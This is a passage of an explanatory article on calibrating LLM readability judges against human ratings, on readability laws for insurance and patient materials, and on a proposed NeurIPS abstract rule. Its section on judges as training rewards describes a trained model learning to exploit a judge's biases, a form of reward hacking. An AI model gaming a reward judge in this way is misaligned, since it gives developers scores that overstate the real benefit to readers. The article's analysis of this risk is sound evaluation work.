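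Real judges often have the same problem. Choi and colleagues tested 56 combinations of a model answering exam questions and another model judging the answers. The judge would have saved human labels in only six of them, and in none on a second benchmark with questions about images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would have saved labels on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini did save labels on an easier benchmark.

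The correction is more useful when a conference already has the judge's error rates from an earlier year. It still works if the share of unreadable abstracts has changed, provided the catch rate and the false alarm rate have not. That is a strong assumption for readability, because if most of this year's unreadable abstracts are only barely unreadable, the judge will probably catch a smaller share of them.

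The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. A single reader who mislabels one abstract in five has the same error rates as the invented judge, and would also report that 26 percent are unreadable. If readers make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three reduces the share of wrong labels to about 10 percent and the reported share to 18 percent. A vote of five reduces them to 6 and 15 percent. Yes-or-no labels therefore need several readers per text. Having several readers per text matters less for an average rating, because random differences between readers mostly cancel out. The average of 300 ratings is more precise if they cover 300 abstracts once than 100 abstracts three times.

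### A bias that looks like a trend

The second invented example is about change over time. Readers give a conference's abstracts an average of 2.50 out of 5 in both an earlier and a later year. The judge scores every abstract 0.40 points too high, and adds another 0.30 if an AI system has polished it. The share of polished abstracts rises from zero in the earlier year to 60 percent in the later one.

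| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' average | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Bias on every abstract | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Extra for polished text | 0 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Judge's average | 2.90 | 3.08 | 0.18 |

The judge's scores rise by 0.18 points although nothing has changed for readers. The rise comes from the judge's bias toward polished text, because the share of polished text changed between the two years. The judge's constant bias is larger, but it is the same in both years and cancels out. Scoring more abstracts would only make the false gain look more certain.

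Calibrating on human ratings from only the earlier year would not help either. The conference would measure a bias of 0.40 and subtract it from both averages, giving 2.50 and 2.68, which leaves the difference of 0.18 unchanged. It needs ratings from both years, or from polished and unpolished texts separately. A bias that differs between polished and unpolished texts could produce the rise in the judged readability of NeurIPS abstracts after 2022, and no one has measured whether the six judges have it.

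Measuring such a bias to within 0.2 points by comparing two groups of texts takes about 120 texts per group, if the gap between the judge's and readers' ratings varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Having the judge and readers rate the same abstracts before and after polishing would probably take fewer texts, because each abstract's topic stays the same.

A differential bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed data in which a developer adds plain-writing rules to an AI system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The rules improve the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shorten it, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The new version therefore appears 0.08 points worse on the judge's scores alone. After a correction based on 15 human-labeled items per version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points, with a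 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

In that example, the judge and the human labels had an agreement of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Arawjo shows that agreement this high does not prove that the judge works, though many researchers would accept it as proof. In simulations with biased judges and five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. The likely reason is that random error hides a small bias, so the same bias more often produces a significant result when there is less random error.

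*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real data in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for Qwen, where its catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 0.38, than for Gemma, where the difference was 0.09. Using separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8, so even the best correction was well off with a judge this poor.

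### Combining a few ratings with many scores

The best correction was a version of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't require a catch rate or false alarm rate, and it also works for ratings on a scale. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the general approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

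People rate a small random sample of the texts, and the judge scores all of them. The version called PPI++, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, present it, starts from the human average and adjusts it:

estimate = readers' average + λ × (judge's average on the unrated texts − judge's average on the rated texts)

The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain harder or easier texts than the rest. If the judge is too generous by the same amount everywhere, both of its averages are too high by that amount and the difference is unaffected. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores count. With m rated and n unrated texts, the best value is:

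λ = n ÷ (n + m) × (covariance of readers' and judge's scores) ÷ (variance of judge's scores)

A judge whose scores are unrelated to the readers' gets a weight of zero, which leaves the human average. The 95 percent interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √[variance of (reader's score − λ × judge's score) ÷ m + λ² × variance of judge's scores ÷ n]

Suppose a conference has 2,000 abstracts and readers rate 100 of them. The readers' ratings average 2.60, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The judge's scores average 3.20 on these 100 abstracts and 3.30 on the other 1,900, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and they correlate with the readers' ratings at 0.7. Then λ is 0.89 and the estimate is 2.60 + 0.89 × 0.10 = 2.69. The estimate is higher than the readers' average because the judge scored the rated abstracts slightly lower than the rest, which suggests they were slightly harder to read. The interval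 is 2.57 to 2.80. With the human ratings alone, it would be 2.44 to 2.76, about a third wider.

Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels, where ρ is the correlation between judge and readers and N is the total number of texts:

effective labels = m ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − m ÷ N)]

In the example, 100 ratings give as precise an estimate as 187 would alone. The gain depends heavily on the correlation. The best judge of scientific summaries in Cachola and colleagues' comparison had a correlation of 0.56, which would make 100 ratings equivalent to 142. The Dale-Chall formula, at 0.37, would make them equivalent to 115. Both correlations are with averages of about 20 ratings per summary, so the gain would be smaller with one rating per abstract. It would probably also be smaller within a single conference, where abstracts differ less in difficulty.

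Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the first invented example has a squared correlation of 0.17. PPI++ would at least not make the estimate worse there, since it would rely mostly on the human labels, and it would make 200 of them about as informative as 235.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested several corrections to judges' scores on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, and the corrections used human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons. The goal was intervals that contain the true result 90 percent of the time. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, intervals from uncorrected scores never contained it. Intervals from PPI++ contained it close to 90 percent of the time and were about a third as wide as those from the Rogan-Gladen formula. But they were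 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the standard formula would have given intervals of roughly 0.24 to 0.26 from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. These judges seem to have saved no human work, which fits the other results from Chatbot Arena, where judges often disagree with voters.

The method needs a random sample of the texts it will describe. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version becomes biased if the share of good texts differs between the rated texts and the rest, so ratings of last year's abstracts are not enough for this year's. Some texts can, however, be more likely to be sampled than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) chooses which comparisons to show people as the results come in, and weights each answer by the inverse of the probability that its comparison was chosen. A conference could collect more ratings for abstracts near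 a cut-off and use the same weighting to correct for the uneven sampling.

### What correction did for university marks

Correcting the average score of a group of texts is easier than correcting the score of a single text. Corsi and colleagues tested corrections to individual scores on marks for psychology assignments. They used 153 assignments to choose prompts and fit corrections, then applied both unchanged to the other 608.

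All three models compressed the marks. When people marked two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The combined models marked assignments 11.6 points too high if people had given them less than 50, and 11.9 points too low if people had put them in the top class (70 or more). The models also marked slightly too low overall.

Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude Opus 4.6's marks corrected the overall offset and reduced the average error from 7.39 to 6.71 points. The compression was harder to correct. Stretching the marks to match the average and spread of the human marks raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.49, but it also raised the average error from 7.39 to 7.58 points.

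Stretching moves every mark further from the average, even marks that were on the wrong side of it. Suppose the average is 61 and a model gives two assignments 64 each, while people gave one 68 and the other 58. Doubling the distance from the average turns both of the model's marks into 67, which reduces the first error from 4 points to 1 but increases the second from 6 to 9.

When a marker has limited information, its marks are more accurate if they are somewhat less spread out than the human marks. The average squared error is smallest when the spread of the machine marks equals the spread of the human marks times the correlation between the two sets. At Nottingham, Claude's marks had 0.83 times the human spread, but their rank correlation with the human marks was only 0.46, so by this standard they were too spread out, even though the best assignments still got marks that were too low.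 A readability judge with a modest correlation will have the same problem at the ends of its scale, where a rule would probably set its cut-off.

The distribution of marks in a whole group is easier to recover than the correct mark for each paper. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoids extreme scores and had it sort 1,000 imaginary papers into six categories, from strong reject to strong accept. It put 312 in "weak accept", which should have had 250. A correction based on 200 human-labeled papers lowered the estimate to 265. The correction does not show which papers were in the wrong category.

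### Prompts and panels

A prompt that works well at one institution may not work well at another. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model and ranked them by accuracy at each of three universities. The correlations between the universities' rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median of about zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best prompt overall contained no marking criteria, while the best one for Cambridge contained the full set. Part of this could be chance, because the comparison had only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham. But a conference that uses 30 rated abstracts to choose a prompt would have the same problem.

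Telling the models to counter the tendency to give middling marks improved none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate. Giving the models the usual distribution of grades reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT-5.4.

Accuracy differed between universities even with the same prompt design. The combined marks were off by 8.3 points on average at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. The models are less accurate on marks outside the 60s, and Manchester Metropolitan has more of these, but this difference explains only 0.4 of the 3.1-point gap. Corsi and colleagues conclude that validating a model elsewhere does not justify using it locally. If accuracy in marking one subject doesn't carry over between three British universities, there is little reason to expect a calibration on popular science summaries to hold for machine learning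 abstracts.

Using several models seems like an obvious remedy, but it only removes errors that the models don't share. Among assignments with the same human mark, the errors of any two models correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. All three were wrong in the same direction on 63 percent of the assignments, compared with the 19 percent to expect from independent errors. The variance of an average of k judges, relative to that of one judge, is:

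relative error variance = [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

Averaging three judges whose errors correlate at 0.76 leaves 84 percent of a single judge's error variance, so the typical error falls by only 8 percent. If the errors were independent, it would fall by 42 percent. At all three universities, the combined mark was about as accurate as the best single model's, but using it doesn't require knowing in advance which model is best.

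Agreement among a panel of models is weak evidence that their scores are right. The three models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people. However, some of the apparent model error may come from the human marks. Each assignment had only one official mark, and if that mark was too low, three accurate models would all appear to score too high. Only several independent human marks per assignment could distinguish the models' errors from the markers'.

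Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, improved a panel by predicting which judges to trust for each text. For each of ten judges, they trained a small model to predict from features of the text, including its Flesch score, whether that judge's score would be close to the human score. The system then averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Its scores for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents correlated better with human scores than those of any single judge or fixed panel. But the small models were trained on human scores from the same datasets used to test the system, so the method still needs local ratings.

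### Single abstracts, new texts and new models

An editor can use conformal prediction, which builds intervals from past errors, to estimate how far the judge's score for a single abstract might be from the human rating. In the simplest version, people rate 100 random abstracts, and the editor sorts the gaps between their ratings and the judge's scores from smallest to largest. If the 91st gap is 1.1 points, then an interval of 1.1 points either side of a new score will contain the human rating about 90 percent of the time. For a score of 3, the interval would run from 1.9 to 4.1, which is too wide to enforce a cut-off at 2.5.

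*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests nine more refined methods, which use the judge's token probabilities. It suggests treating a wide interval as a warning that a person should check the score. But the 90 percent is an average over all texts, so the intervals could be right much less often for a subgroup such as AI-polished abstracts.

All these estimates assume that nobody has adjusted the judge to the texts used to check it. Arawjo warns that changing the prompt after looking at disagreements counts as adjustment, because the judge's errors will then be smaller on those texts than on others. The conference should use one set of rated abstracts to choose the prompt and a second to fit the correction. If it plans to enforce a cut-off, it needs a third set to count how many readable abstracts the finished system rejects.

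The calibration applies only to the model, prompt and configuration that were tested, and Arawjo recommends publishing all three. Corsi and colleagues point out that companies can change a model without announcing it, and advise repeating the validation whenever the model changes. This doesn't have to involve new human ratings because, as Fiedler notes, a new judge can score the texts that people have already rated. Scoring a fixed set of rated abstracts every month would reveal a change in the judge larger than its usual variation between runs. Detecting a change in how authors write requires people to rate new abstracts.

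## What happens when a readability score becomes a rule or a training target

US states have written readability formulas into law since at least 1981. The West Virginia Legislature's *Minimum policy language simplification standards*, from that year, require life, accident and sickness insurance policies to score at least 40 on Flesch Reading Ease. Such a requirement gives writers a reason to raise a text's score, and the easiest way to do so may not help readers. An LLM judge would create the same problem if a conference used it to screen abstracts or a company used it to train a model.

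### Insurance policies

NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state chart from the association of US insurance regulators, lists minimum Flesch scores of 40 in Arizona and Indiana, 45 in Connecticut and Florida, and 50 for most of the policies that Colorado regulates. Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no such rule. Even 40 was a demanding target for insurers, since Flesch scored a standard car insurance policy at 10.

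The New York State Senate's *Requirements for the use of readable and understandable insurance policies* sets the minimum readability score at 45 and specifies how to count words and sentences. A semicolon or colon counts as the end of a sentence. An insurer could therefore put a semicolon in the middle of every 30-word sentence, halve the average sentence length and gain about 15 points. The count also leaves out medical terms, words that the policy defines and wording that the law requires. Insurers often can't avoid these words, but customers still have to understand them.

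Besides applying the formula, New York requires a policy to be coherent, use everyday words where practicable and present its sections in a meaningful order. A state official has to approve the policy and can accept a lower score.

A document's length and organization can make it too hard to follow without affecting its Flesch score. *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy* (Bach, Cude and colleagues, 2025) describes a 91-page California homeowners policy that defines "dwelling" on page 16 and replaces the definition on page 82, with no page reference connecting the two.

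It is unclear whether these laws have improved understanding. Michael Blasie, a law professor, counted 778 plain-language laws across the United States. Researchers had studied only a handful of them, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Blasie on Plain Language Laws*.

The best recent evidence on insurance is discouraging. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 2,500 US homeowners whether a typical policy would cover losses such as an electrical fire. Some saw the relevant passage from the country's most common policy template, while others answered from general knowledge. Seeing the passage raised accuracy on three of the seven questions with clear answers, made no difference on one and lowered it on three, including the fire question, where accuracy fell from 53 to 21 percent. Across the seven questions, average accuracy was about 49 percent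 with the passage and 50 percent without it, yet people who saw the passage were more confident.

Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that many people stopped reading, or stopped reading carefully, once they thought they had the answer. In the passages that lowered accuracy, the opening pointed to the wrong answer and later text reversed it. A formula that ignores the order of ideas cannot detect such a reversal. The experiment did not compare policies that meet a minimum score with policies that don't, so it did not test the laws themselves.

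More thorough rewriting can help. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which the best-performing group correctly answered about half of the questions on original contracts and about two thirds of those on simplified ones.

### Grade levels for patient materials

Health agencies usually recommend a school grade instead of a Flesch score. *The Readability Study* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2024) lists several such recommendations. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises grade 5 to 6 or below for adults with low health literacy, Britain's National Health Service advises grade 6 to 9, and two Australian state health departments advise grade 8. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has advised about grade 6 for most information on health risks. Mac and colleagues note that the evidence behind these thresholds is unclear.

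A randomized trial with 2,235 Australian adults tested the effect of grade level. The researchers took patient information on sciatica and knee osteoarthritis written at grade 14 and produced versions at grades 12, 10 and 8 by shortening sentences, replacing long words and adding some bullet points. They kept the key messages and length the same. Each participant read both topics at one grade level and then answered 14 questions.

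| Grade level | Correct answers out of 14 | Rated ease of reading out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 14 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

Lowering the text from grade 14 to grade 8 had no detectable effect on knowledge or even on how easy the text felt. The trial was large enough to make this fairly convincing. With about 560 people per group and a standard deviation of 2.7, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions is about 0.3 questions, so the grade 8 version is unlikely to have raised scores by more than about 0.2 questions. Mac and colleagues also found no sign that people with low health literacy benefited more. But the original material was already written for patients, so simplifying a badly organized text might do more.

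Explaining terms had a much larger effect in a small trial, *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*. Sixty patients saw health records with the abbreviations either left in or spelled out. Comprehension was 62 percent with the abbreviations and 95 percent when they were spelled out. This edit would usually worsen a text's Flesch score.

*Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*, another trial, tested a tool that helps people write health information. The trial's primary outcome was the text's grade on SMOG, a readability formula, so a better score became the goal. A lower grade would show that the tool changed the writing, but given Mac and colleagues' result, it would be weak evidence that patients understood more.

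### The threshold proposed for NeurIPS

In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, two researchers propose a readability rule to pilot at NeurIPS 2027. Software would check each submitted abstract's Flesch score, average sentence length and parse depth (how deeply its phrases are nested), using the NeurIPS 2022 median as the threshold. In the first year, authors would get a warning if their abstract was flagged. In later years they would have to revise it, though they could explain in writing why a passage needs specialist vocabulary. The researchers would count the rule as a success if the average Flesch score rose by five points at NeurIPS 2028.

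Although the paper calls for calibrated human judgments, the drafted rule includes none, either for setting the threshold or for measuring success.

The following edits show what five Flesch points can mean. They start from an abstract with seven sentences of 22 words each and 1.94 syllables per word, close to the average for highly cited NeurIPS papers.

| Edit | Change in Flesch score |
|---|---|
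| Split two of the seven sentences | +5.0 |
| Replace "demonstrate", "methodology", "approximately" and "utilize" with "show", "method", "about" and "use" | +5.5 |
| Add "A key is a stored summary of an earlier word that the model can look up." | +5.8 |
| Replace "SGD" with "stochastic gradient descent (SGD)" | −1.6 |

In general, raising the score by five points requires cutting about five words per sentence (5 ÷ 1.015) or 0.06 syllables per word (5 ÷ 84.6). The first two edits may make the abstract slightly more pleasant to read, but they don't explain anything. The third explains a term and raises the score by about the same amount, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of improvement. The fourth would help a newcomer but lowers the score, so the readability rule conflicts with another of the paper's proposals, which would require authors to expand every new acronym.

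Adding sentence length and parse depth doesn't do much to prevent this. Splitting a sentence usually improves all three measures at once.

Authors could reach most of the five-point goal just by complying. Flesch scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points across NeurIPS papers. If they follow a bell curve and every author below the median edits the abstract just enough to reach it, the average rises by:

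12 ÷ √(2π) = 4.8 points

The success criterion would therefore mostly measure whether authors had obeyed the rule.

The paper presents the median as a way to prevent further decline, but the threshold is also stricter than this suggests, because half of the 2022 abstracts scored below that year's median Flesch score. The paper's own abstract might not pass either. Its Flesch score is unusually good, but its sentences are longer than those in 56 percent of NeurIPS abstracts since 1987, and its parse depth is greater than in 59 percent. The medians for 2022 alone could be slightly different.

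The result also depends on the software. One program the authors used counts 22.75 words per sentence in their abstract, and another counts 31.42. That difference alone changes the Flesch score by 8.8 points, more than the rule is supposed to achieve. *The Readability of Contracts* (Arbel, 2024) found that readability tools can differ by up to 4.6 grades on identical text. A conference would have to name one program and version, and submitters could then tailor their abstracts to its quirks.

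### Asking readers instead

The NeurIPS paper also proposes a 100-word plain-language summary for each paper, which is closer to what readers need. The summary would be written for someone like a graduate student in another subfield and would use no acronyms that the paper itself introduces. One measure of success would be a survey asking NeurIPS readers how well they understand papers outside their own subfield.

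This would be a better measure than a formula because it depends on actual readers. But it would record how well people think they understand, and the results for the homeowners and for Google's simplified texts suggest that readers can become more confident without understanding more.

NeurIPS could test whether the summaries improve comprehension by showing some readers only the abstract and others the abstract and the summary, then asking both groups what problem the paper addresses and what it found. Detecting an increase from 50 to 60 percent correct would take about 390 readers per group if each answered one question, or fewer if each answered several. Comparing the two groups in the same year would avoid mistaking a change in who attends the conference for an effect of the summaries.

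### Writing for the judge

An LLM judge would close some of the formulas' loopholes. Swapping a few long words for short ones might not raise its score, and it could in principle penalize an undefined term. But authors could optimize for a judge too, and chatbots make this easy.

The simplest method is to ask a chatbot for 20 versions of an abstract, score them all with the judge and submit the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 versions will score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average version. The expected benefit to readers is smaller:

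gain for readers = correlation between judge and readers × gain in the judge's score

Both gains are in standard deviations. The relevant correlation is the one across versions of the same text, which can be much lower than the correlation across different texts. In the eye-tracking study, for example, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and fixations per word across versions of the same paragraph was only 0.23. At that correlation, choosing the best-scoring of 20 versions would improve reading ease by about 0.43 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the gain in the score.

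Authors who know the prompt can write for it. For example, the cell biology advice from the NeurIPS study favors stressing public support for research. If the prompt included that advice, an author could add a sentence about research funding to any abstract, and the judge might score it higher. Authors could also polish their prose, since AI reviewers told to give weight to style strongly favored native-sounding versions of the same papers.

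Keeping the prompt secret would help only partly, because different judges share many preferences. It would also make it hard for authors to contest a decision.

### Judges as training rewards

A developer who trains a model with a readability judge automates this process. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several versions of a text and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then computes:

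advantage = score of this version − average score of all versions

The training method adjusts the model to make versions with a positive advantage, meaning a score above the group's average, more likely and those below the average less likely. Suppose four versions score 3, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3.25, so the last has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, and the model shifts toward whatever distinguishes the last one. If all four score 3, the model learns nothing from them. This would happen often with judges that give the same few scores to most texts. Expected scores, which average over the judge's possible answers, would break the ties but also let the model learn from much smaller biases in the judge.

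Even a modest bias can have a large effect because training repeats this step thousands of times. In the imaginary four-version test, the judge gave 1.5 points for fluent wording but only 0.4 for adding a definition, even though the definition helped readers more. Training a model with that judge would reward fluent wording nearly four times as much as the definition. If the abstract had room for only one of the two changes, the model would learn to make the one that helps readers less.

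A language model grader's measured agreement with readers may not hold once another model is trained on its scores. Researchers measure that agreement on ordinary texts, but the trained model's texts are unusual because they were optimized to score well. To check this, a developer would need new reader ratings of the trained model's output, and preferably comprehension tests that were not used in training.

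Of the examples above, Google's simplifier comes closest to this kind of training, but the judge's scores were used only to revise its prompt, not to train the model. A penalty for lost or distorted information kept the simplifier from raising its score just by leaving out difficult content.

Comprehension improved a lot for medical articles but apparently not in two other areas, and the error check missed at least one change of meaning. Optimizing for a judge can therefore produce text that people understand better, at least when the content is also checked. But changing a prompt gives a model much less freedom to exploit the judge than retraining does, so these results are only weak reassurance about using judges as training rewards.

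### Private feedback or required revision

Most of these problems are much less serious if a score is only private advice to the author. An author has little reason to game a score that nobody else sees, and can ignore a mistaken warning. AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* recommends this kind of use. It advises against judging a whole report by its grade level, but treats a high grade as a good reason to recheck the text. It recommends that writers then circle long words and sentences that readers may find hard, as well as short ones that may be difficult for other reasons.

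Even an inaccurate judge could be useful in this way. In the invented conference described earlier, the judge flagged 80 unreadable abstracts and 180 readable ones. If every flagged author spent ten minutes checking the warning, authors would spend a total of about 33 minutes for each correct flag. That would be worthwhile if even a few dozen readers each saved a minute. If revision were required, 180 authors would have to rewrite abstracts that were already readable, and some of the new versions would probably be worse. *Toolkit Part 7*, a guide for US Medicare and Medicaid materials, gives the potential for harm as one of its reasons for caution about grade-level requirements.

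The main argument for a compulsory rule is that busy authors may ignore advice. The NeurIPS paper cites a study in which medical journals that enforced style guides had more stable or improving readability than those that did not. This is some evidence that enforcement changes writing, but the journals may have differed in other ways, and the study measured style rather than understanding. Allowing authors to justify difficult passages would reduce the harm from false flags, but someone has to read the justifications. NeurIPS accepted about 4,500 papers in 2024, so flagging half of them could produce more than 2,000 justifications, not counting those for rejected submissions.

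The conference could use the proposed first year, with warnings only, to test whether feedback works. It could send private feedback to a random half of the authors, including a score and a list of possibly undefined terms. Readers from other subfields would then answer questions about abstracts from both groups, without knowing which authors had received feedback. If the feedback raised scores but not the number of correct answers, compulsory revision would be hard to justify.
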